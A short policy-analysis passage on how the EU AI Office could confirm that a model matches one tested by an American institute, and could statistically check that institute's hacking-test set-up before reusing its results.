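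Before reusing a test result, the AI Office has to confirm that its model is the same one the American body tested. The American body could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights and list the filters, tools and hidden instructions that came with them. If the European version had a weaker filter, the ability tests would still apply but the safeguard tests would not.

The AI Office could check the hacking set-up itself. It was one of three members that ran the hacking tests in the third joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Repeating 20 of the 300 attempts would be a weak check, because a faulty set-up could also make all 20 fail. Even if the set-up worked, 20 more failures would show only that Heron's success rate was below about 14%.

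A better check uses shorter tasks that Heron sometimes solves. Suppose it solved 60% of 200 such tasks in America. If the AI Office ran the same 200, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points for each score and about 5 for the difference between them. A gap of more than 10 points would probably mean the set-ups differed, and the two teams could compare code, as the American and Singaporean institutes did in the pilot. If the scores were close, the AI Office could accept the 300 attempts and spend its time on languages and manipulation, which the American body hadn't tested.
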